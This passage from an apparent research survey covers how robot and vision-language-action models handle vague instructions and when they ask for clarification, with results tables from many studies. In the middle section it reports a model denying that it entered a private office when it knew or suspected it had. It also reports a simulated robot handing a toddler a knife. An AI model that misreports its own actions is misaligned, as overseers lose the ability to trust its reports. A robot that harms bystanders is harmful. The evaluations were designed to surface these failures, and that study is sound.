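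A simple classifier could identify which kind of prompt each model had received from the model's internal numbers, with over 99 per cent accuracy. The models therefore contained information about the prompt, but it often had little effect on the movement.

### Movements tied to places

A second experiment by Grant and colleagues gives some evidence of what these models learn from demonstrations. They recorded each model's internal numbers during one task, then copied them into the same model while it was running with a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA.

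They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With the copied numbers, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or another block. Without them, it went to the object's new position, so π0.5 can use the picture to guide the arm. But Grant and colleagues conclude that the model's movements are tied to positions in the workspace, not to a concept of the task.

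If they are right, a safe distance in the training recordings may not carry over to a new room. If a demonstrator kept the mug 30 cm from a laptop, a model that mostly reproduces the recorded path has not learned to keep 30 cm away from laptops. Small changes already cause failures with simpler requirements. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, moving a basket five centimetres made the robot drop a tin of soup on the floor instead of in the basket.

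### Scenes with several possible tasks

If a model can usually guess the task from the picture, training does little to teach it what the words mean. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to measure how uncertain the task remains once the training scene is known. The entropy is 0.88 bits for four sets of LIBERO tasks, equivalent to choosing between fewer than two equally likely tasks, and 3.78 bits for the paper's own benchmark, equivalent to choosing among about fourteen.

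Nine models were trained further on 3,750 simulated demonstrations. Seven were vision-language-action models, and the other two also predicted how the scene would change. An "intent score" measured whether the arm went for the right object, route or option, even if it then fumbled the grasp. The table gives the average intent score over four families of scenes for four of the models, with π0.5 also tested without instructions.

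| Model | As in training | Objects swapped | Familiar words in new combinations | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| ACoT-VLA | 92.7% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| π0 | 93.6% | 43.5% | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 22.0% |
| π0.5, no instruction | 14.9% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% |

Without instructions, π0.5 did badly even in familiar scenes, so a model does need language to do well in them. But the drop across each row suggests that the models learned to link whole sentences to particular movements. In the scenes about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", six of the nine models had an intent score of zero after Guo and colleagues swapped the objects. π0 had scored 98.2 per cent before the swap.

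The scenes most relevant to "carefully" have instructions that specify how to move as well as what to move, for example by naming a point to pass through or a final orientation. π0.5 completed 81.3 per cent of these tasks when the instructions matched its training. When the instructions combined familiar parts in new ways, no model completed more than 2 per cent, even though the instructions were clear and the training had covered the movements. A robot that can't follow clear instructions about how to move is unlikely to do better with vague ones.

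Guo and colleagues also tried π0.5 on a real robot, where it succeeded in 20 of 40 runs on instructions from its training and 6 of 40 on new ones. The new instructions described different tasks, which may have been harder. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Its real-robot benchmark has 11 tabletop tasks that share objects and containers, and one of its tests changes only the wording, not the scene or the intended behaviour.

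### Rules that had no effect

People often attach a rule to a task, as in "bring me my pills, but don't go near the stairs". Tabbara and colleagues give two examples of π0.5 breaking such rules in simulation. In one, the prompt included "do not hit or grasp any object", but the arm tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way. In the other, the robot was supposed to open a drawer without touching anything else, but it picked up the bowl and put it on top of the drawer.

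The drawer is the clearer failure, because if the rest of the first prompt asked for the bowl, no movement could have satisfied both parts. We also can't tell from two examples how often this happens. Tabbara and colleagues think it probably happens because the training recordings included no such rules, which fits the other evidence. Getting a robot to obey "without touching anything else" would require recordings that pair those words with cautious movements, or a separate safety filter like the one they built.

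### Seeing, understanding and acting

When one of these robots does the wrong thing, it may have misread the scene, misunderstood the request, or got both right but moved wrongly. Guo and colleagues tried to separate these causes by asking the vision-language part of π0.5 twenty questions about the objects, colours and positions in a scene. It answered two correctly before their training and three after. Even when it answered correctly, the arm did the wrong thing in about half of the related runs.

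Poor vision is therefore part of the problem, but better vision did not solve it. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer vision-language model, answered 19 of the 20 questions. Guo and colleagues attached an action generator to it and trained the combination on 16 tasks. When they swapped the objects, its intent score was 6.3 per cent, against 75.7 per cent for π0.5 with the same tasks. π0.5's extensive earlier training may explain much of its lead, but the result shows that a model can describe a scene well and still fail to act accordingly.

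General-purpose models can also control robots, though they weren't built for it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in their written answers, but in the simulation Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

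Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed these experiments to bring out failures, and they caution that the results don't reflect real-world rates, so the 30 per cent is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do something similar. The comparison between text and simulation is more informative, because the same models did much better when they only had to read about the situation.

That comparison helps separate perception from understanding. A robot might bring the knife because it doesn't recognise the toddler or the knife, or because it doesn't grasp that toddlers shouldn't have knives. When a written description gives the model the facts about the scene, the model only has to judge what to do. The models answered well in text, so ignorance about knives is an unlikely explanation, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the models often failed to understand their environment.

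But whoever writes a description also chooses what to mention, so including a toddler strongly hints that the toddler matters. A camera image shows the toddler along with the furniture and gives no such hint. The model might recognise everything in the picture and still not connect the toddler with the knife. This could be tested by giving the model a complete written inventory of the room, with the toddler as one item among fifty. If it still brought the knife, poor vision would not be the explanation.

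Jindal and colleagues found a similar gap between text and video on ASIMOV-2.0. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue more broadly that efforts to align AI with human values are falling "dangerously short" in robots, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

One apparent advantage of controlling a robot with a general model, rather than a vision-language-action model, is that a person can ask it what it did and why. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the answer may be false. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so better cameras wouldn't fix the problem. To know whether the robot followed her instruction, the speaker needs a record of where it went as well as its own account.

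### Could broader training do better?

Hand-made forms can leave out quantities that matter. Feng and colleagues' form has entries for distance, speed and turning, but "gingerly", said about a full mug, also concerns tilt and grip. The path-following cost function in *Hey Robot!* had no term for distance to people. A demonstration contains all of these quantities, including those no engineer thought to list. With enough varied recordings, a model could learn how they change together, and that "near the sink" allows less distance on a crowded counter than on an empty one.

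The tests described above may also understate what broad training can do. Both Grant and colleagues and Guo and colleagues studied models after further training on a narrow set of tasks, which can damage a model's existing abilities. Guo and colleagues say that their results don't rule out improvement from more varied data. They note that π0.7, a later model in the same series as π0.5, reportedly follows instructions better thanks to more diverse data and richer context. In the scenes about spatial relations, π0.5 had an intent score of 45.5 per cent after the objects were swapped, while its predecessor, π0, scored zero. The two models differ in more than their data, though, so the difference in data may not account for all of that gain.

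Guo and colleagues also varied the training of π0.5 on 16 tasks. Giving each task five wordings instead of one raised the intent score from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent when the objects were swapped, and from 41.5 to 53.0 per cent when the instructions were also new. When only the instructions were new, the score barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.0 per cent. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised every score by a few points but did little to narrow the gap between familiar and new instructions.

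General-purpose models are improving quickly too. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Astra, a general-purpose model, recently beat state-of-the-art vision-language-action models at handling objects. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 operate a robot dog without human help. It was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks people had completed in an experiment less than a year earlier. Opus 4.1, the model available for that experiment, had got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

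This is good evidence that broad training makes robots more capable, and some evidence that it makes them better at following clear instructions. It is weak evidence about vague instructions, because none of these tests compared how a robot interpreted "near" or "carefully" with what the speaker meant. A broadly trained model could closely match what most people mean by "carefully" and still be wrong about what the person in the room means. The students who rated "slightly agree" disagreed widely about one adverb, and more recordings would reproduce that disagreement.

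A vision-language-action model is also harder to correct than a form. If the arm keeps passing 10 cm from the resident's laptop, telling it to "stay 30 cm away" will help only if the model has learned to connect stated distances with movements. Otherwise, someone has to record new demonstrations and retrain the model, or add a filter around the model with the distance set as a number.

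## Deciding when to ask: a calibrated test of uncertainty

A robot that is unsure what "carefully" means can ask the speaker. If it asks about every instruction, it saves her little effort, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking. In Feng and colleagues' system, GPT-4o used its own judgement to decide when to ask, and it asked in 8 of 60 attempts. Other researchers have looked for a rule they can test.

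### When a question is worth its cost

The basic rule from decision theory is that a robot should ask when the answer would reduce its expected loss by more than the loss from asking. Suppose that the robot loses 10 points for acting on the wrong reading of an instruction and 2 points for asking a question. If it is 70 per cent sure of its reading, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. A correct answer would remove all of that loss, so the robot should ask. At 90 per cent, the expected loss is only 1 point, so it should act. The break-even point is 80 per cent.

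That point depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a mistake is 100, perhaps because the robot is carrying boiling water, the robot should ask unless it is at least 98 per cent sure. If the penalty is 1, it should never ask. Somebody has to choose these penalties, as with a planner's weights.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) traces the rule to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work on when an experiment is worth its cost, and proposes that people behave similarly, asking when their best available action risks a large loss. If there are several possible questions, the method in *Value of Information* (2026) calculates the net gain from each and picks the best one, or none if no question is worth asking.

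An answer can be informative without helping with the decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about her but couldn't affect the choice, whereas asking when she has to arrive could.

All of this assumes that a figure such as "70 per cent sure" is accurate. If a language model assigns 90 per cent confidence to answers that are right only 70 per cent of the time, the robot will act when it should ask.

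### How KnowNo sets a cut-off

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with a system called KnowNo. Most later work on calibrated asking builds on KnowNo or uses it for comparison.

1. PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
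2. The model has to name the correct option by its letter. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. The program discards every option whose score is below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples in which the right option is known. The program ranks the scores that the model gave to the right options, from highest to lowest, and takes the score at this position, rounded up:

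position = (number of examples + 1) × target success rate

Suppose the right options in nine examples scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a target of 80 per cent, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.30. For 90 per cent, it is the ninth, 0.10. The table applies both cut-offs to some invented scores.

| Instruction | Scores of the five options | Target 80% | Target 90% |
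|---|---|---|---|
| Bring me the apple | 0.93, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | Act | Act |
| Bring me a cola | 0.75, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | Act | Ask |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | 0.48, 0.35, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 | Ask | Ask |
| Put the drink away | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06, 0.04 | Act | Ask |

The method works because, if the new instruction comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the score is at or above the cut-off of 0.30. This is true even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability.

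Nine examples can't support a target of 95 per cent, because the position would be ten and there are only nine examples. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several. To allow for an unlucky draw of examples, they also calibrated for a stricter target than they needed. With 400 examples, a target of 85 per cent means calibrating for about 89 per cent.

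The last row of the table shows how this differs from the basic rule. With a target of 80 per cent, the robot acts on a reading that scores only 0.50, because no other option reaches 0.30. If 0.50 were the true probability, the expected loss would be 5, using the earlier figures, and the robot should ask. KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong but not how much harm its mistakes do, because it counts bringing the wrong soda and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure each.

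### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, only some of which the model was given. The other fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with "Simple Set", which uses the same scores without calibration and adds options until their scores reach a chosen total. They adjusted that total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

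| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

For every hundred tasks in the kitchen, KnowNo asked for help 67 times and completed 25 more tasks than a robot that never asked. If a failure counts as 10 penalty points and a question as 2, asking avoided 250 points and added 134. The balance would change in a real kitchen where fewer instructions were unclear than in the researchers' deliberately tricky mix.

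Sorting takes several steps, and a robot that is right 85 per cent of the time at each of three independent steps gets all three right only 61 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore represents each past task by the lowest score that a right option received at any step, so that the target applies to the whole task.

A worse model leads to more questions. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still found the right plan 87 per cent of the time in the kitchen scenarios, but it needed help in 86 per cent of them. Meeting the target is therefore weak evidence of how well a model interprets instructions, since a robot could meet it by always asking for help, even if its model couldn't interpret them at all.

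### What the success rate leaves out

The guarantee holds on average across all instructions. If 85 per cent of a resident's orders are about drinks and the robot gets all of those right, it can get every order about the stairs wrong and still meet an 85 per cent target.

It also holds only for situations like those in the calibration set. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting examples in its user's own home, where she tells it what she meant each time. Four hundred such exchanges would be a lot to ask of her. If she later moved or began using the robot for new jobs, the old cut-off might no longer suit her instructions.

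The intended meaning also has to be among the options. KnowNo's fifth option helps because, if it passes the cut-off, the speaker can supply a meaning the model didn't list. But if the model gives a listed option nearly all the probability, the robot will act on it without asking.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan for 87 per cent of the tasks but completed only 76 per cent, because it sometimes couldn't carry out the plan.

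### When the answer is a distance

Ren and colleagues included vague words in KnowNo's tests, but gave each one a short list of exact meanings. "Near", "close to", "beside" and "next to" could mean left, right, in front or behind, so the robot never had to work out a distance. "A few" could mean two or three. The robot asked for help with 69 per cent of the instructions about position and 79 per cent of those about number.

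An engineer could list distances as options, such as 30 cm, 50 cm and 1 m, but would then have to choose the spacing. Conformal prediction can also produce a range. Suppose a robot has guessed the distance people wanted on nine past occasions and was off by 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 25, 30 and 45 cm. For a target of 80 per cent, it uses the eighth-smallest error, 30 cm. If its next guess is 50 cm, the range extends 30 cm on either side, from 20 to 80 cm.

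A range always contains more than one distance, so a robot that followed KnowNo's rule would always ask. The basic rule is more useful here: ask only if the answer would change what the robot does. On the landing, one route passed 0.3 m from the stairs and the other 1.5 m. If the speaker's preferred margin is between 0.4 and 1 m, the robot should take the long route whatever the exact figure, so it doesn't need to ask. If the margin is between 0.2 and 0.8 m, either route could be right, and the robot could ask whether it may pass 0.3 m from the stairs. That question has two possible answers, so a method like KnowNo could calibrate it.

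None of the methods covered here uses calibrated uncertainty to decide when to ask what margin or speed a speaker meant, and it isn't clear that anyone has done so. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) comes close. It puts a calibrated range around the robot's next movement, and the robot asks an expert for feedback when the range is wide. But the range covers what the expert would do, not what a word meant. Feldman and colleagues calibrated the region where a person would stop a robot, which is a kind of margin, but their method doesn't decide when to ask.

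The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* asks about distance without mentioning a number. If a person's demonstrations with a coffee mug were inconsistent about how close it came to her, the robot shows her two paths that differ mainly in that distance, tells her what to compare, and asks which she prefers. In simulation, this approach recovered the intended score 13.0 per cent better on average than a standard method after five questions, and up to 30.8 per cent better in one setting after four.

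Twelve people then answered ten such questions for each of two tasks. Both the choice of questions and the explanations improved what the robot learned. But the researchers had told the participants what to want, including keeping the mug away from the laptop and the person, so the study doesn't show how well the method learns participants' own preferences. The number of questions was also fixed, so the robot decided what to ask but not whether to ask.

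The robot learns a weight for each distance. With a weight alone, further away is always better, so the robot can't represent more complicated preferences. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), one person wanted the robot to stay at least half the width of the countertop away from a stove that was on. Another wrote, "Past a certain distance, I don't care where the robot is."

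### Later tests of uncertainty

According to *Introspective Planning* (2024), KnowNo asks too many questions when instructions are clear. The paper's method improves the language model's reasoning about ambiguity before calibration, and reached the same targets with fewer unnecessary questions. The surgical robot system in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) instead compares each instruction with 120 past examples labelled ambiguous or clear. It acts only if the instruction resembles the clear examples and not the ambiguous ones. Otherwise, it asks the surgeon.

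Sometimes the robot knows what the speaker wants but can't do it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extended conformal prediction to cover this case. A trained control network proposes ten movements, another network predicts their results, and a Gemini model describes the results in words. A second Gemini model scores the descriptions along with "none of the above". If a single movement passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out, and if several options pass, it asks what the speaker meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements.

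The model's scores improved when it first had to guess what the speaker might have left unsaid. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", it considered that the speaker might be right-handed or left-handed. When it had to reason step by step instead, it often asked for clarification on almost every instruction.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system with 80 scene-instruction pairs, half of them ambiguous, for a target of 85 per cent. With ambiguous instructions, asking raised its success rate to 15 percentage points above that of a similar system without calibration. That is 3 more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

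A doubtful movement early in a task can cause trouble later, so calibrating the choice of a movement doesn't ensure that the whole task succeeds. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore sets the threshold for requesting an expert's help by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed.

A model's internal numbers can also reveal ambiguity. In a vision-language model, attention determines how much each word draws on each part of the picture. When the instruction mentions "the apple" and the picture shows two, attention tends to peak in two places. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) trains a small network to recognise such patterns, which also show where the ambiguity is.

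They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how many ambiguous instructions the detector catches with how often the instructions it flags are in fact ambiguous. The detector scored 0.846 on test data like its training data and 0.765 on new real photographs. When the same model had to answer yes or no after comparable training, it scored 0.683 and 0.713. A yes-or-no version with more extensive training scored higher than the detector, at 0.907 and 0.836, but its attention no longer showed the problem in a readable way.

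On the real photographs, the detector caught 87 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, but about a third of its alarms were false. It also learned mainly from scenes with objects similar to each other. If a robot had to stay "near the stairs" and there was only one staircase, a single peak over the stairs would not show that "near" was vague.

### Looking before asking

A robot that is uncertain because it can't see enough may not need to ask. If a label faces away from the camera, the robot can move the camera and read the label. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave a vision-language model three choices: look from another position, ask the user or select an object.

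They tested a robot arm in nine scenes, once with each of four methods. The new method, which let the robot move its camera and ask questions, found the right object in all nine. Two methods that could ask but not move the camera succeeded in seven and failed when the object was out of view. In five scenes, the requested object was visible but the first view lacked a detail, such as small print. The new method could get that detail by moving the camera, while the other two had to ask.

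In two scenes the user wanted a particular medicine but hadn't said which, so the robot still had to ask. Looking first improved the question, because the robot could name the medicines instead of describing their packaging.

In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged Spot robot explore to find out what a task required. (Their system is also called CLUE but is unrelated to Abrini and Chetouani's.) Told to find the barrel with the hazardous contents, the robot located possible barrels, pulled the tarps off two of them and read the signs underneath. A language model, GPT-5.1, kept a list of confirmed facts, hypotheses and things still to check.

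The robot completed 13 of 15 tasks, each attempted once. It completed 14 when it had step-by-step instructions, while a planner that never revised its initial plan completed 3. In one failure, someone asked for "something to carry my robot outside" and the robot suggested a packing box instead of a cart. A short question might have prevented this, but the robot's six types of action did not include asking the user for more information.

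Looking also has drawbacks. Spot took an average of 223 seconds per task, compared with 175 with step-by-step instructions, and a robot that pulls off a tarp may damage something. By the same basic rule, the robot should look if the view is likely to change its choice and looking is less trouble than asking. But looking won't show how far from the stairs the speaker wants the robot to stay.

Researchers often set by hand the threshold at which a robot starts exploring. In Xu, Lan and colleagues' *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026), a robot explores if the best match between an object and its stored pictures scores 0.85 or less. Users can't infer from this figure how often the robot will be right, as they can from KnowNo's 85 per cent.

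### Training models to ask

Telling a language model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted text assistants either asked about everything or asked vague questions that didn't bring out the missing information. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so stronger models may do better. Most of the figures below are for questions about financial tables, and some of those questions left out a detail such as the year.

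| Method | Asked when the query was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompted to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Trained with rewards for asking | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it asked more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones. Training on examples improved its answers, but the trained model never asked for clarification.

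Li and colleagues' method adds two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer, so a question that doesn't draw out the missing information earns little. The other adds 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. When the researchers removed the second reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries.

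Even the trained model asked many unnecessary questions. In the full dataset, 16 per cent of queries are ambiguous. At that rate, for every 1,000 queries the model would ask about 140 questions about ambiguous queries and 218 about clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary.

Huang and colleagues' method, CLEAT, trains more directly on the benefit of asking. It runs the same conversation several times from the same point, with and without a particular question, and compares the results. A small network learns to predict the difference, and the assistant asks when the prediction is positive. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT beat the best competing method by 13.2 percentage points on a travel task.

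Both methods rely on practice conversations in which a program already has the right answer or can score the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, and the assistant doesn't know the limit. A robot could practise with simulated speakers too, but for "stay away from the stairs" the researchers would have to give each speaker a preferred distance. Unless those distances came from real people, the robot would learn to ask about distances the researchers had made up.

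## What experiments show about people answering robots' questions

A simulated speaker always answers the robot's question correctly, but real people mishear questions, leave out details the robot needs, or walk off before it has finished asking. Whether asking helps the robot depends on how people respond. Researchers were testing this long before robots ran on large language models.

### How people ask each other

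People often stop one another to sort out misunderstandings. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded relaxed conversation among families and friends in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, about once every 1.4 minutes.

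In every language, most of these signals were of the same three types. Listeners could say "Huh?" to show that they had a problem without identifying which part of the remark caused it. They could ask about one part, as in "Who?" Or they could offer a guess for the speaker to confirm, as in "She had a boy?" A robot can similarly say "I don't understand", ask "Which cup?", or point at a cup and ask "This one?"

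People generally asked the most specific question they could. In good conditions, the estimated chance that a listener would say "Huh?" or something like it was 39 per cent. It rose to between 76 and 78 per cent when there was noise, two people spoke at once or the listener was busy. When "Huh?" didn't solve the problem, the listener's next attempt was usually more specific.

A guess takes longer to say than "Huh?", but it saves the original speaker work, because she can answer "yeah" instead of repeating everything. On average, the question and answer together were no longer than the remark they clarified.

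Many of these repairs dealt with words the listener hadn't heard, so the rate doesn't show how often people query a vague word such as "near". The speakers were also still there to answer. On Reddit, where the speaker may have left, people often start repairs that nobody completes, according to *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025). A robot's question could also go unanswered if the robot sends it to the phone of a resident who has gone out.

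### Requests that people can act on

In Tellex, Knepper and colleagues' *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), a team of robots assembled IKEA furniture and asked a person for help when something went wrong, such as a table leg lying out of reach. The robots were requesting action rather than clarification, but their wording still had to be specific, because a person learns about as little from "Please help me" as from "Huh?"

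The program gave each possible sentence a score:

score = probability that the listener does the intended thing, given the sentence

If there are two white table legs, a listener who hears "the white leg" has to guess, so the score is about 0.5. Adding "on the black table" raises the score to nearly 1. A simpler version of the program checked only how well the words fitted the leg, and it chose the shorter phrase because each added detail might fit badly.

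People online read a robot's request, then chose which of five videos showed what it was asking for. Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

| Request | Right video chosen |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template | 47% |
| Words that fit the object | 52% |
| Words chosen with the listener in mind | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

Sixteen people then worked alongside the real robots. When the robots said "Please help me", 57.1 per cent of the people's attempts to help were free of errors, compared with 77.6 per cent when the robots used words chosen with the listener in mind. The robots got the help they needed within a minute 80 per cent of the time with the chosen words and 70 per cent with "Please help me", but that difference could easily be due to chance.

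Most of the failures online came from ambiguous requests. For example, many people confused the white leg "near the black table" with the one under it, a reasonable mistake because a leg under a table is also near it. A robot trying to clear up a vague instruction can therefore cause another misunderstanding by using a vague word itself.

### Choosing the most informative question

If a speaker says "bring me a book" and there are four on the shelf, the robot could ask about colour, size or title. Deits and colleagues (2013) chose the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty:

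information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. If a person could want any of four books with equal probability, the robot's uncertainty is 2 bits. Suppose two of the books are red, one is white and one is black. The answer to "What colour?" will be "red" half the time, which leaves 1 bit, and will otherwise identify the book. On average, 0.5 bits remain, so the question gains 1.5 bits. If two books are large and two small, asking about size gains 1 bit. If all four titles differ, asking for the title gains 2 bits, so the robot should ask for the title.

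But the speaker may not remember the title. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) therefore also considered which questions are easy to answer. They had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close the picture, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Text came first for books, drinks and packaged treats, colour for cups and bins, and shape for soft toys. Size came last in all six categories. The system asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses the ranking to break ties.

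In an online test based on 120 scenes, the system's first question led to the right object 88.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 79.4 per cent when Gemini 3.0 Pro, the model that worded the questions, could ask any question, and 73.7 per cent when it had to pick one feature by itself. Participants also found the system's questions the easiest to answer.

This supports the principle that Deits and colleagues used. A current model can write more fluently than the furniture robots of 2014, but the questions it chose itself were less useful than the ones a short formula chose for it.

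The test is weaker evidence that the memorability ranking helps, because Terashima and colleagues didn't include a version that used information gain alone. They also kept only scenes in which one well-chosen feature would identify the object, which favours a system that asks about one feature. Their system listed the possible answers, such as red, orange or white, while Gemini sometimes just asked which colour the person wanted. The list alone may explain part of the improvement. The test didn't use a robot, and nobody answered a follow-up question.

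### Fetching with and without questions

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017) studied the drawbacks of asking questions in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*. They compared a robot that never asked, one that always asked and one that asked only when unsure. Sixteen people each used speech and pointing to make 54 requests for items on a table in front of a Baxter robot. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. For half the participants, the items were 45 cm apart, so it was easy to tell which one they were pointing at. The other participants stood further away, and their items were 15 cm apart.

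When the robot asked, it held its gripper over an item and said "this one?" The researchers gave each outcome a score:

- right item: +10
- wrong item: −12.5
- question: −6
- waiting for more information: −1

A right choice is worth 22.5 points more than a wrong one. If we ignore the option to wait, a question is worth asking only if it raises the robot's chance of being right by at least 6 / 22.5, or about 27 percentage points. If only two items are possible and the answer will identify the right one, the robot should ask when it is less than 73 per cent sure. This is the basic rule for the value of asking. The researchers first based the numbers on how many seconds each action lasted, then tuned them in trials.

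The table shows how the robot that asked when unsure compared with the other two.

| Compared with | Items close together | Items far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 11.1 points more accurate, no significant difference in time | No significant difference |
| Always asking | 1.05 s faster, no significant difference in accuracy | 3.28 s faster, no significant difference in accuracy |

When the items were far apart, all three versions were right more than 97 per cent of the time, so questions could hardly improve accuracy. A request in that layout took 5.86 seconds on average, so a delay of 3.28 seconds was considerable.

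Constant questions did not give the highest accuracy when the items were close together, although Whitney and colleagues had expected them to. The extra questions gave the speech recogniser more chances to make mistakes, and it repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". Such errors make a question less valuable. If the robot mishears one answer in ten, the 73 per cent threshold in the two-item case falls to 63 per cent. Speech recognition has improved a lot since 2017, so this should be a smaller problem now, at least in a quiet room.

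The robot ignored phrases such as "to the left of" and found the right item by asking questions, but six of the 16 participants came away thinking that it understood those phrases. Its questions hid this gap, and someone who later relies on the robot to understand such phrases may be disappointed.

Whitney and colleagues studied when a robot should ask questions. They contrast this with earlier work by Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) on which kinds of question help a robot learn a new skill.

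Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues' *Take That for Me* (2025) describes a robot that handles requests such as "Take that for me" when it can't see the speaker. The robot turns towards the voice, looks for a pointing gesture and, if it is still unsure, has GPT-4o write one question. When the speaker was out of view, its results were about twice as good as those of a version that neither located voices nor asked questions. When the robot could already see the speaker, they were about 1.3 times as good. Because the other version lacked both abilities, the comparison doesn't show how much the question contributed.

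### Tidying a desk, with a picture to confirm

"Tidy the desk up" leaves out much more than "bring me a book" does. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, built a chatbot that asks about such requests, for example whether the books should go on the shelf or stay stacked on the table. It then produces a picture of the finished scene, which the user can accept or reject. (An earlier system is also called CLARA. As Oyama and colleagues describe it, that one classifies commands to robots as clear or as "ambiguous or impossible", and asks about the ambiguous ones.)

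Six people tried the new CLARA on three household scenes and compared it with Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture without asking questions. In a third setup, CLARA asked the questions and Gemini made the picture. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| System | Picture matches what I wanted | Satisfied with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no questions | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| CLARA's questions, Gemini's picture | 2.97 | 3.17 |
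| CLARA's questions and picture | 2.90 | 3.37 |

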